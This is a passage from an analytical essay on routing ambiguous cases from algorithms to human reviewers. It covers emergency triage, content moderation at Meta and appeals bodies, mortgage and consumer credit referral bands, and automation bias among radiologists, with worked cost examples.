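A prototype for emergency departments shows the same tendency. *Digital First Responder* (2026), an article from the operations research society INFORMS, describes a test of the medical model MedGemma on 100 cases from a handbook. The model assigned each case a level on the five-level Emergency Severity Index. It chose the exact level in 56 cases and ranked 2 too low, so it must have ranked the other 42 too high. The article compares the 56% with 59% for humans, but the human figure comes from a separate source, so it doesn't show how triage nurses would have done on these cases.

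The developers chose this caution because a missed emergency can be fatal and an unnecessary check usually isn't. That makes sense for a single patient, but a department has limited staff. Suppose 200 patients arrive in a day, 20 of them truly urgent, and staff can see 60 promptly. The hospital can set a high or a low cut-off for flagging a patient as urgent.

| | High cut-off | Low cut-off |
|---|---|---|
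| Urgent patients flagged | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Other patients flagged | 18 of 180 | 72 of 180 |
| Total flagged | 34 | 91 |
| Flagged urgent patients seen promptly | 16 | 12 or 13 |

The low cut-off reduces under-triage from four patients to one, but it flags 91 people for 60 places. If staff see the flagged patients in order of arrival, about a third of the urgent patients wait too long, so fewer are seen in time than with the higher cut-off.

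Much of this harm comes from reducing a score to a single "urgent" label. If staff saw the 91 flagged patients in order of their scores, the 34 from the high cut-off would still come first, and the remaining 26 places would probably include one more urgent patient. Cai and Zychlinski cite Argon and Ziya (2009), who found that using more priority classes can lower the average cost of waiting, and Van der Zee and Theil (1961), who proposed a separate class for customers the classifier is likely to misjudge. In a hospital, that class would give doubtful cases their own place in the line, so they would not have to wait behind every flagged patient or among those the software considered healthy.

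## Content moderation: tests and platform records

Social media platforms close far more cases automatically than hospitals do, but they publish much less about how those decisions turn out. Researchers have used public collections of comments and videos to test which posts a platform should send to its reviewers. Evidence on the platforms' own decisions comes mostly from company reports, employees and appeals.

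### Which comments moderators should see

Moderators can read only a small share of what people post, and platforms have often sent them the comments that software rates most toxic. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared this practice with sending moderators the comments the software is least sure about. Its benchmark, CoToMoD (Collaborative Toxicity Moderation in the Wild), scores a model and its moderators as a team. The researchers trained models on Wikipedia discussion comments, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites.

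Suppose moderators can read a share $\alpha$ of all comments. The measure assumes that they decide those comments correctly, and it uses the model's label for the rest. This gives

$$\text{team accuracy} = \text{model accuracy} + \alpha \times \text{review efficiency},$$

where review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the model had labeled wrongly. For example, take a model that labels 930 of 1,000 comments correctly and moderators who can read 100. If those 100 include 10 of the model's errors, team accuracy rises from 93% to 94%. If they include 40, it rises to 97%.

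When a well-calibrated model rates a comment 98% likely to be toxic, the comment almost always is toxic, so the moderator usually just confirms the label. When the rating is 50%, the label is wrong about half the time. In the experiments, reviewing uncertain comments first raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. On the Wikipedia comments, this helped the team more than switching to any of the better models.

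The gain in review efficiency shrinks as moderators read more comments. The models flagged harmless comments more often than they missed toxic ones, so moderators who work far enough down the toxic list find many errors there. The toxic-first order eventually has the higher review efficiency, and this happened sooner on the news sites, where only about 2.5% of comments were toxic.

The toxic-first order also helps people whose posts the software misclassifies as toxic with high confidence. For example, a comment that quotes a slur to condemn it may get a very high toxicity score. A moderator would see that comment under the toxic-first order, but the uncertain-first order would leave it among the cases the software treats as clear. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest sending moderators a mixture of likely toxic and uncertain comments if only moderators may remove content.

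Meta prioritizes posts in its own queue by how serious they are, how fast they are spreading, and how likely they are to break the rules. Ranking by likelihood alone would resemble the toxic-first order. Adding severity and spread is reasonable, because the CoToMoD measure counts a missed insult and a missed death threat as equally bad.

The news comments also show why a platform's overall accuracy can be misleading. The standard model's accuracy rose from 92.3% on Wikipedia to 96.3% on the news sites, but calling every news comment harmless would have been about 97.5% accurate. The model was much worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones on the news sites, where it gave a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one 78% of the time, compared with 97% on Wikipedia.

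### Two ways to be inconclusive

A moderator may be unable to decide because either the post or the rule is unclear. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) let language models answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition" when asked whether a post breaks a rule. The models chose one of the inconclusive answers in fewer than 5% of cases, although an "Unknown" option can make models abstain far too often.

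"Inconclusive evidence" covers problems such as a missing transcript or an ambiguous video frame, and those posts go to senior reviewers. "Inconclusive definition" means that the policy doesn't cover the post or contains conflicting definitions. Those cases lead to updated guidelines or further training of the model. Without a clearer rule, reviewers might decide similar posts differently. Somebody still has to decide the post while the policy team works on the rule. The experiments measured the choice between trusting the model and escalating, so they don't show whether this routing leads to better verdicts.

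A second, much simpler model makes that choice. It estimates the chance that the language model's answer is right from the probabilities behind the answer, the model's stated confidence and any inconclusive answer. To set the threshold for escalation, Bachar and colleagues count the errors the system trusts ($M$), the errors it escalates ($K$) and the correct answers it escalates needlessly ($U$), and minimize

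$$C = c_e M + (c_r - c_e)K + c_r U,$$

where $c_e$ and $c_r$ are again the costs of an error and a review, with $c_r$ set at about 64% of $c_e$. They based the cost of an error on the business a platform loses when users leave, which excludes most of the harm to users themselves.

With GPT-4o-mini on a set of English texts, this method had a cost of $38, compared with $132 for the best single-signal method, and cut escalations from 331 to 148 out of about 900 cases. But $C$ isn't the amount a platform would spend, because the formula subtracts $c_e$ for each error caught even though catching it already lowers $M$. This has the same effect as treating errors as twice as expensive.

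The total cost can be recalculated from the published accuracy scores, which imply that 105 of the 148 cases escalated by the new method were errors, compared with 117 of 331 under the older method. Review efficiency therefore doubled from 35% to 71%. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 64, the total is about 14,000 for the new method, 24,500 for the older one and 15,000 for trusting the model every time. The new method therefore saves 43% over the older method, but only 7% over having no reviewers.

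Results were weaker on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. Even by the study's own formula, two of the nine language models cost more with the new method than with no review. Most of the researchers work for Zefr, a vendor in this field. The models they tested were well behind the best of 2026.

Bachar and colleagues also had the models reason step by step before answering, but left these runs out of their results because reasoning inflated the models' confidence and made it less accurate. Confidence may have risen because a model that has just argued for "yes" will give "yes" a high probability whether or not the argument is sound. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, however, reasoning helped models choose when to escalate, especially when the prompt stated the cost of an error. A platform that takes confidence from answer probabilities therefore has to test its confidence threshold again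 after turning reasoning on.

### How Meta's human review is shrinking

Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it was using language models to take posts out of review queues when it was "highly confident" that the posts broke no rule. This is a rule-out verdict, since the post stays up and no person looks at it. Meta argued that reviewers would have more time for posts that were more likely to violate its policies.

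In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years and depend less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that have supplied moderators. Meta reports that in early tests, AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

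Meta considers drug sales and scams well suited to AI because offenders keep changing their tactics. A threshold tuned on past cases also goes out of date fastest in those areas, so the plan depends on Meta noticing new tactics and updating its models quickly.

*Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026. For some types of violation, Meta aimed to automate at least 90% by the end of the year. If older software sends 100 posts to review, people would have decided all 100 before the change, about 50 after it, and at most 10 for the types of violation covered by the target. The older software may still find as many posts ambiguous, but a language model now decides about half of them, so AI is no longer limited to triage for those posts.

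Meta told the Financial Times that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* cites an insider who said the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that oversight is too weak for such a fast rollout. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) also reports an internal complaint about a lack of performance metrics, which Meta rejects.

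The Guardian reported further complaints in November. One employee spoke of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Others said the AI misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta repeated the 13% and 10% figures in its reply.

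Both sides could be right, because an average can be good even when results on hard cases are poor. Suppose 1,000 posts are waiting for review, of which 800 are routine and 200 depend on context.

| Who decides | Errors on 800 routine posts | Errors on 200 context-dependent posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide all | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Model decides all | 15 | 72 | 87 |
| Model decides routine posts, people the rest | 15 | 60 | 75 |

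The model makes 13% fewer errors than people overall, but it does worse on the posts that most need judgment. To justify ending human review of those posts, Meta would have to show that the model does better than people on them in each language.

### Who decides that the queue may shrink

Meta itself decides when to deploy a moderation model. Its policy is to compare the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and to deploy the model only once it consistently does better than the current process. Meta mentions accuracy benchmarks for each model but doesn't give their values. Its Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, can make recommendations about deployment but can't block it.

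Human review also reduces the future need for reviewers, because Meta trains its technology on their decisions. As people decide fewer posts, Meta gets fewer recent examples of how people would judge new slang or a revised rule. A model trained on old decisions can also copy the reviewers' mistakes, and a test that treats similar decisions as correct would count those mistakes as successes.

Meta estimates the prevalence of violating content, meaning the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. Meta wrote in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI would help produce these estimates from the next report onward. If the measuring model misses the same violating posts as the enforcement model, those posts stay online and are left out of the estimate. Human review of a random sample would reveal the error.

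### Meta's own error figures

Meta estimated that in December 2024 one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding action against large-scale spam attacks. It then switched off some automated systems, raised the confidence needed for removal and sometimes required several layers of review. For less severe violations, it began to rely more on users to report a post before it acted, so many doubtful posts stayed up without review unless somebody complained.

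Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) records a drop of more than 75% in weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States. Violent and graphic content on Facebook became more common, which Meta attributed partly to its enforcement changes. The prevalence of this content had already risen from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09% in the first quarter. Any higher removal threshold involves this trade-off, although Meta also tried to limit the increase by improving its guidance.

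Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures. Removals were correct more than 90% of the time on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. These rates are close to the best case for December 2024, in which one removal in ten was wrong. Much of the 75% reduction may therefore have come from removing fewer posts, though that figure and the worldwide rates cover different regions.

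Meta also stressed that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Most of those posts were ones nobody would consider removing. With hundreds of billions of posts in the quarter, even 0.01% would mean tens of millions of wrongful removals. The share of removals that were mistakes is more relevant to a person whose post was removed.

### What appeals reveal

Users in the European Union can take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handled disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other platforms from April 2025 to March 2026 (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It judged whether each decision had followed the platform's own rules.

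| Disputed decision | Cases where the centre saw the content | Overturned | Approximate rulings without the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post removed | Nearly 600 | 52% | 1,200 |
| Post left up | More than 2,100 | 63% | 1,100 |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% | 5,000 |

When a platform doesn't supply the content, the centre can rule for the user by default. Counting those rulings would raise the overall reversal rate from 59% to 88%, but they show only that the platform didn't supply the content. Even the reviewed cases may be unrepresentative, since platforms supplied the content for only some disputes.

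A 52% reversal rate doesn't mean that half of all removals are wrong, because people choose whether to complain. Let $e$ be the true error rate, and suppose that people whose posts the platform wrongly removed are $k$ times as likely to complain as the rest. If the dispute body never errs, the reversal rate is

$$r = \frac{ke}{ke + (1-e)}.$$

If the error rate is 10%, as in Meta's figures, $k$ must be about 10 to produce a reversal rate of 52%. If the error rate is 30%, $k$ must be about 2.5. The appeals data are therefore compatible with Meta's estimate but can't confirm it. Similarly, a change in the reversal rate could reflect a change in the platform or in who appeals.

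The figure for posts left up is valuable because platforms publish little about wrongly cleared posts. It suggests that many user reports were justified, but about two-thirds of the reviewed cases concerned hate speech, so it is limited evidence about other rules. The figures also combine human and automated decisions, and nearly all of them predate Meta's March announcement, so they are more useful as a baseline for later years than as a test of the new models.

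Suspended accounts are the hardest to check. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, whose English-teaching business had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged its accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. Meta denied the appeal after a week and allowed no further review. Constantin describes the rejection as automated, although under Meta's policy people make the final decision on such appeals. Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about, so those cases aren't evidence against its language models.

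The Oversight Board has not filled this gap. It once asked Meta to publish the number of account restrictions by country, with reasons. Meta now treats the request as complete and implemented "in part", because its EU reports contain such data for member states. Users elsewhere have no equivalent data. The Board has also agreed to review, for the first time, how Meta disables accounts.

A successful appeal may also come too late. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of activity and the next day cited an AI tool that had been scanning profiles. In Brazil, Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours, which is longer than the No Kings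 suspension lasted. Appeals to Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average.

### What the platforms leave out

The European Commission says a standard EU template now makes it easier to compare how many moderation decisions each platform makes on subjects such as scams or the protection of minors. But the number of removals doesn't show how many were wrong. Meta's precision figures come closer to showing this, but they don't separate automated removals from human ones or break the results down by language. They also exclude posts that Meta hid or demoted and accounts that it suspended.

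The largest omission in Meta's integrity reports is the number of posts that a language model takes out of the review queue and the share of those posts that broke a rule. The reports also don't show how often reviewers overturn a model's label on the posts that still reach them.

A random audit of the dropped posts would estimate the share that broke a rule. If that share were 3%, a sample of 1,000 posts would estimate it to within about one percentage point. Sampling 50 languages separately would take 50,000 reviews, a modest number for a company that was removing millions of posts a day in late 2024.

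## Credit: referral bands and lending records

Lenders get better feedback than social media platforms because they eventually learn whether each borrower repaid, though they don't learn whether the applicants they refused would have. Lenders have long sorted applications into three bins, approving the safest, declining the riskiest and referring the rest to an underwriter, a person who assesses the risk of a loan. The referred applications are called the referral band, which is lending's version of the ambiguous bin.

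### How two cut-offs create the band

Suppose a loan earns the lender 1,000 if the borrower repays and loses 5,000 if the borrower defaults. Without underwriters, the lender should approve every applicant whose probability of default, $p$, is below 1/6 (16.7%), where the expected gain equals the expected loss.

Underwriters can improve on that rule for applicants near the cut-off. Let $g$ be the gain from a good loan, $L$ the loss from a bad one and $c$ the cost of a review. Underwriters refuse a share $d$ of the applicants who would default and, by mistake, a share $f$ of those who would repay. The average value of a referral is then

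$$V(p) = (1-f)(1-p)g - (1-d)pL - c.$$

Referring is the best choice when $V(p)$ is higher than both the value of approving, $(1-p)g - pL$, and the value of declining, which is zero. If a review costs 100 and underwriters refuse 60% of future defaulters and 10% of good applicants, the referral band covers default probabilities from 6.5% to 27.6%. If they refuse only 40% of defaulters and 20% of good applicants, the band narrows to between 13.6% and 18.4%. A lender therefore needs to know how well its underwriters decide the cases inside the band to set it sensibly.

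### Desktop Underwriter's four labels

Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from American lenders, provides them with software called Desktop Underwriter (DU). DU estimates how likely a loan is to become seriously delinquent and returns a recommendation. Fannie Mae's *B3-1-01, Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) still requires the lender to approve or decline each application.

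| Recommendation | Meaning | What the lender can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve/Eligible | The risk is acceptable and the loan meets the rules | Verify the data and approve |
| Approve/Ineligible | The risk is acceptable, but Fannie Mae's rules or buying preferences exclude the loan | Correct the data and resubmit, or underwrite manually |
| Refer with Caution | The risk is too high for automated approval | Correct the data and resubmit, underwrite manually if the loan type allows it, or decline |
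| Out of Scope | DU can't assess this kind of loan, borrower or property | Underwrite manually |

Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU) has no "decline" label, so it refers even the riskiest loans. It labels risky loans Refer with Caution and unfamiliar ones Out of Scope. A lender may underwrite a Refer with Caution loan manually but must manually underwrite an Out of Scope loan, according to Fannie Mae wording reproduced in Homebuyer.com's *Fannie Mae Guidelines*.

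The limits of a referral band can change even when the risk of the loans stays the same. According to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-06, Approve/Ineligible Recommendations* (2023), a loan can meet every stated requirement and still be ineligible because its combination of features falls outside what Fannie Mae currently wants to buy.

Some referrals come close to being refusals, even though a person nominally makes every decision in this ordering design. Fannie Mae's *B3-5.1-01, General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) sets no minimum credit score for loans that go through DU. For manual underwriting, it generally requires a score of at least 620 for a fixed-rate loan and 640 for an adjustable-rate one. A borrower with a score of 600 can qualify through DU, but if DU refers the application, the lender usually can't sell the loan to Fannie Mae, even if an underwriter would approve it. The lender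 could still keep the loan or offer a different one. The EU's SCHUFA ruling deals with a similar question about when a credit score amounts to a decision.

Lenders also have a financial reason to follow the label. Fannie Mae offers a limited waiver of certain guarantees that lenders give about their underwriting, but Refer with Caution loans don't qualify, so a lender that overrules the software takes on more of the risk of a mistake.

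### Who decides better inside the band

The strongest comparison of human and algorithmic underwriting comes from a large American car lender. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that loans underwritten by an algorithm were 10.2% more profitable and defaulted 6.8% less often than those underwritten by people.

From 2013, the lender randomly sent each application to the software or to a human underwriter. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. Jansen and colleagues reported in 2021 that the software lowered the default rate by 1.6 percentage points, from about 23.5%, and raised profit by 2.7 points, from 26.4% of the amount invested. Interest rates on its loans were also 0.44 points higher, which explains part of the extra profit but makes the lower default rate more surprising.

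The results by loan type are a problem for triage-only designs. People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, people did much worse, while the software's results stayed fairly stable. A workflow that automated the easy cases and left the hard ones to people would have given underwriters the loans they handled worst.

The underwriters' incentives may be partly to blame. Car dealers auction loans to competing lenders, and an underwriter can win more auctions by offering generous terms. This lender required an exception and a higher interest rate when a risky borrower wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Human approvals clustered just below that limit. Among loans in that range, the software's had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' after three years. An underwriter with no stake in winning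 auctions might do better. The experiment compares full automation with human underwriting. It doesn't test a referral band directly, because the underwriters weren't reviewing cases that software had found doubtful.

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. The suppliers subscribed to a platform whose neural network recommended a credit limit for each customer. In November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider for raising or lowering that limit. The platform told them to use it if they had private information about a customer.

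Suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommendations, and their customers' payments improved more than those of the control group's customers. The extra discretion measurably improved credit risk only for customers that were private companies without social media accounts. When suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on more credit risk but also gained more sales.

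The data ended in February 2019, too soon to show long-term losses. One measure of success was a later credit score from the same platform, so it partly reflects the model that the suppliers were adjusting. Costello also sat on an advisory board of the company that ran the platform.

The results of these two experiments are consistent if people add value mainly when they know something the software doesn't. A complicated file may give an underwriter more numbers to misjudge, but a supplier who visits a customer every month may know that the customer's business is recovering. An uncertain score doesn't show whether the reviewer has this kind of extra knowledge.

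Later evidence from a lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang suggests the same. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions drew on more soft information, which is hard to record in a database. They added less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. The lender had replaced its loan officers' decisions with AI in 2021, then brought the officers back in mid-2023 to decide with AI recommendations. The reversal suggests that full automation had drawbacks for this lender, although other conditions also changed during those years.

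How a lender introduces the recommendation may also matter. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

There is also evidence that automation can help applicants who would normally fall within a referral band. Khoei cites research by Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024) in which automated underwriting extended credit to high-risk borrowers without making default more likely.

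### Re-entering data until the label changes

A lender could misuse the referral band by making its model artificially uncertain about a group, but most documented gaming is by staff. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) examines almost a quarter of a million consumer loan applications. The rating software used only hard information, meaning facts that a lender can record as numbers, such as income. Loan officers couldn't change the formula, but they entered the data and their pay depended on how much they lent.

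When an application fell short of the cut-off, an officer could change an entry and run the software again. Berg and colleagues found that officers increasingly used repeated attempts to move loans over the cut-off. They found this by comparing applications on either side of the cut-off and by looking at what happened when it changed.

Loans with more attempts were more likely to default. That would have no obvious explanation if the edits had only made the data more accurate, so the default records provide evidence of manipulation. An edit log alone can't provide that evidence, because officers also make repeated attempts to correct honest mistakes.

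Paying staff by volume can also raise default rates without any false data. Agarwal and Ben-David's *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014) examines an experiment in which a bank switched loan officers from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. The officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and default rates rose by 28%. Loan officers also gained more influence over approvals. If a lender pays its referral staff this way, sending them more doubtful cases could increase its losses.

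Mortgage lenders can also try again, since Fannie Mae tells them to correct wrong data and resubmit the file to DU. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022) lists a warning for an unusually high number of resubmissions, which may indicate manipulation. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Potential Red Flag Messages* (2026), a list from November, omits that warning but includes one for a resubmission that changes a property from an investment to the borrower's main home. Neither warning affects DU's recommendation, so it is up to the lender to investigate.

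### The dispute over a score of 620

A cut-off can also change how carefully people work on either side of it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders made many more mortgages to people with a FICO score just above 620 than just below. FICO is the most widely used American credit score, and a higher score means lower risk. Yet Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) found in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* that loans just above 620 defaulted more often than loans just below.

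They attributed this to securitization, the practice of bundling loans and selling them to investors. In their account, investors were more willing to buy loans with scores above 620. Lenders expected to pass those loans on, so they had less reason to check the borrowers carefully.

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, argued instead that lenders adopted the cut-off because of underwriting guidelines from Fannie Mae and its competitor Freddie Mac. Lenders then screened applicants below 620 more carefully, whether or not they planned to sell the loans.

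The cost example above shows why a jump in defaults is weak evidence of carelessness. Applicants on both sides of the band's lower edge have a 6.5% probability of default. On one side, the lender approves everyone, and 6.5% of the loans go bad. On the other, underwriters screen out 60% of the future defaulters, so about 3% of the approved loans go bad. The default rate more than doubles at the cut-off even though the lender has set it in exactly the right place.

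Keys and colleagues replied that their critics had wrongly pooled loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, as Bubb and Kaufman (2011) recount. Keys and colleagues also argued that the 620 rule applied only to loans with little documentation. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) then reported that screening in this part of the subprime market depended on how often and how quickly lenders could sell their loans.

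The dispute is about why lenders screened less closely above a credit score of 620. Under both explanations, they screened applicants below 620 more closely, which kept out some borrowers who would have defaulted. Neither explanation can establish how many reliable borrowers were also kept out, because those people never got the loans.

### Refused applicants leave no repayment record

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because the lender's own decisions determine which outcomes it observes. Suppose 1,000 applicants in the band have the same score, 12% of them would default, and the underwriters are as accurate as in the first example.

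| | Would repay | Would default | Default rate | Does the lender see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All referred applicants | 880 | 120 | 12% | No |
| Approved | 792 | 48 | 5.7% | Yes |
| Refused | 88 | 72 | 45% | No |

The lender's records show a default rate of 5.7%. If its developers retrain the model on these records, the model will assign such applicants a 5.7% risk. The referral band starts at 6.5%, so the software will approve all 1,000 automatically. Profit falls from 452,000 to 280,000, because the recorded default rate was low only as a result of the underwriters' refusals, and underwriters no longer review these applications.

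The lender would eventually correct this mistake as the new loans went bad, but it might never correct one at the other end of the band. If the software wrongly gives a group of good applicants a 30% risk, the lender declines them all and never collects the evidence that would prove the score wrong.

One remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the software would decline. If 200 of them have a 30% risk, the lender loses about 160,000 and learns their default rate to within roughly 6 percentage points. If their true risk is 15%, the loans make a small profit and the lender learns that it should have been referring these people. Defaulting also harms borrowers, so the lender has to weigh that harm as well as its own losses. It costs less to get data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders, but these data cover only people who were able to borrow elsewhere.

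The gap affects research as well as lenders. The car loan experiment can compare defaults only among loans the lender made. Costello and colleagues note that most lending data don't reveal good borrowers whom a lender turned away. The earlier escalation experiments have the same gap because they scored language models against a lender's past approvals.

### Shocks and slow feedback

Even a carefully set band can become wrong in a recession. Suppose everyone's risk of default doubles but the scores stay the same. The cut-offs of 6.5% and 27.6% should then move to stated risks of 3.2% and 13.8%. If the lender doesn't move them, the software approves applicants with a stated risk of 5% and a real risk of 10%, and each one costs the lender 110 more on average than a referral would have. Underwriters also spend time on applicants who would be cheaper to decline. As in the earlier cost example,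 the number of referrals doesn't change.

The pandemic also made some of the data less informative. Under the CARES Act of March 2020, American lenders that let borrowers pause payments generally had to keep reporting those borrowers as up to date if they were up to date before the pause. This protected people from lasting damage to their credit records, but a score based on those records could miss a borrower's financial trouble.

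Such errors take a long time to show up in defaults. In the car loan data, the extra gap between human and software underwriting just below the 125% limit was 0.4 percentage points after 12 months, which was not statistically significant. It reached 4.3 points after 24 months and 8 points after 36. A lender that looked only at first-year defaults would have missed the problem and might have made two more years of bad loans. Checking a sample of new approvals by hand gives an earlier warning, although it relies on an underwriter's opinion instead of a repayment record.

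A lender can also cause a shift by changing the score it uses. Fannie Mae now accepts VantageScore 4.0 as an alternative to the classic FICO score and has approved a third model, FICO 10T, for future use. The minimum for manually underwritten fixed-rate loans is still 620, but a 620 from one model may not indicate the same risk as a 620 from another. Lenders may use either of the two accepted models, as long as they use the same one for every borrower on a loan, so a lender might be tempted to choose whichever score clears the minimum. An auditor would need both scores to detect this.

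## What reviewers do with the label

A triage-only design assumes that reviewers form their own view of each case. A low overturn rate can't confirm this, because reviewers may leave labels alone either because the labels are right or because they approve whatever they see. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of labels that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong labels that reviewers overturn, and $f$ the share of right labels they overturn by mistake. The overturn rate is

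$$\varepsilon d + (1-\varepsilon) f.$$

If 1% of labels are wrong, careful reviewers who overturn 90% of the wrong labels and 1% of the right ones will overturn about 1.9% of all labels. If 10% of labels are wrong, inattentive reviewers who overturn only 10% of the wrong labels and 1% of the right ones will also overturn 1.9%. To learn which kind of reviewer it has, an institution needs to test them on cases whose correct answer it already knows. Researchers have run such tests mostly on radiologists.

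### Experiments with wrong labels

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They believed an AI system was suggesting grades, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

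| Radiologists | Correct grades when the label was right | Correct grades when the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the wrongly labeled mammograms correctly. These figures compare correct labels with wrong ones, so they combine the help from a correct label with the harm from a wrong one. Neighboring grades can also lead to the same next step, so a wrong grade isn't always a wrong verdict.

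Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied a real product, Lunit, in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the British screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and read them again with the software six weeks later. On the 14 cancers the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software, a drop of four or five cancers per reader.

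False alarms from the software had the opposite effect. The readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 healthy women whose images the software had wrongly marked. The software gave each mark a suspicion score and showed anything that scored 10 or more out of 100, so a low score may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces an example in which the marks on a normal mammogram scored 35 or lower and the number of readers who wanted a recall fell from six to two. The readers always read the images unaided first, so they may also have become less inclined to recall anyone the second time.

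In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), false alarms misled the least experienced radiologists. Nine radiologists checked 20 scans for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, once with AI and once without. The AI gave a false finding on half the scans. Without AI, the three least experienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings of those spots. With AI, that fell to 7. The three most experienced were certain in 19 both times. With AI, the least experienced also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for the false findings, up from 9 without it.

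The same software raised the beginners' sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Following a label is a good strategy for a reader who is less accurate than the software, and these scans included no aneurysm that the AI had missed. Two of the nine readers also said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences.

Some studies found less deference to AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) found that the odds of a second reader correcting a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI as from a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. An eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), found no significant change in sensitivity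 or reading time with AI. According to DOTmed, low scores seemed to help the radiologists move faster through normal cases, and high scores led them to look more closely.

Deference does the most damage in the ambiguous bin, where the labels are least reliable. In Taib and colleagues' test, readers using the AI failed to catch about 45% of its misses that they would have caught unaided. If the reviewers in the earlier cost example see the model's label and fail to catch the same share of its errors, their error rate on the 60%-confidence group rises from 4% to about 21%. A review in that group then costs 26 instead of 9, which is still less than the 40 it costs to close the case. In the 90% group, a review costs 12 or 13, depending on how much the correct labels help, and closing the case costs 10, so showing reviewers the label makes those reviews no longer worth the money.

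### Rare cases and queues of hard ones

Reviewers also respond to the mix of cases in their queue, even without a label. People searching images miss a target more often when it is rare. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The usual explanation is that people stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report a target, while their ability to tell targets from other things stays about the same.

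Some of this is reasonable. Let $\pi$ be the share of cases that are positive, and let $L$ be how many times likelier the evidence in a file is if the case is positive than if it is negative. With $c_m$ the cost of a miss and $c_a$ the cost of a false alarm, the cheapest policy is to call a case positive when

$$L > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c_a}{c_m}.$$

The first fraction is 99 when 1% of the cases in a queue are positive and 1 when half are. A reviewer who moves from the 1% queue to the 50% queue should therefore act on much weaker evidence. But reviewers may keep their old habits after the software changes the queue, or adjust too far.

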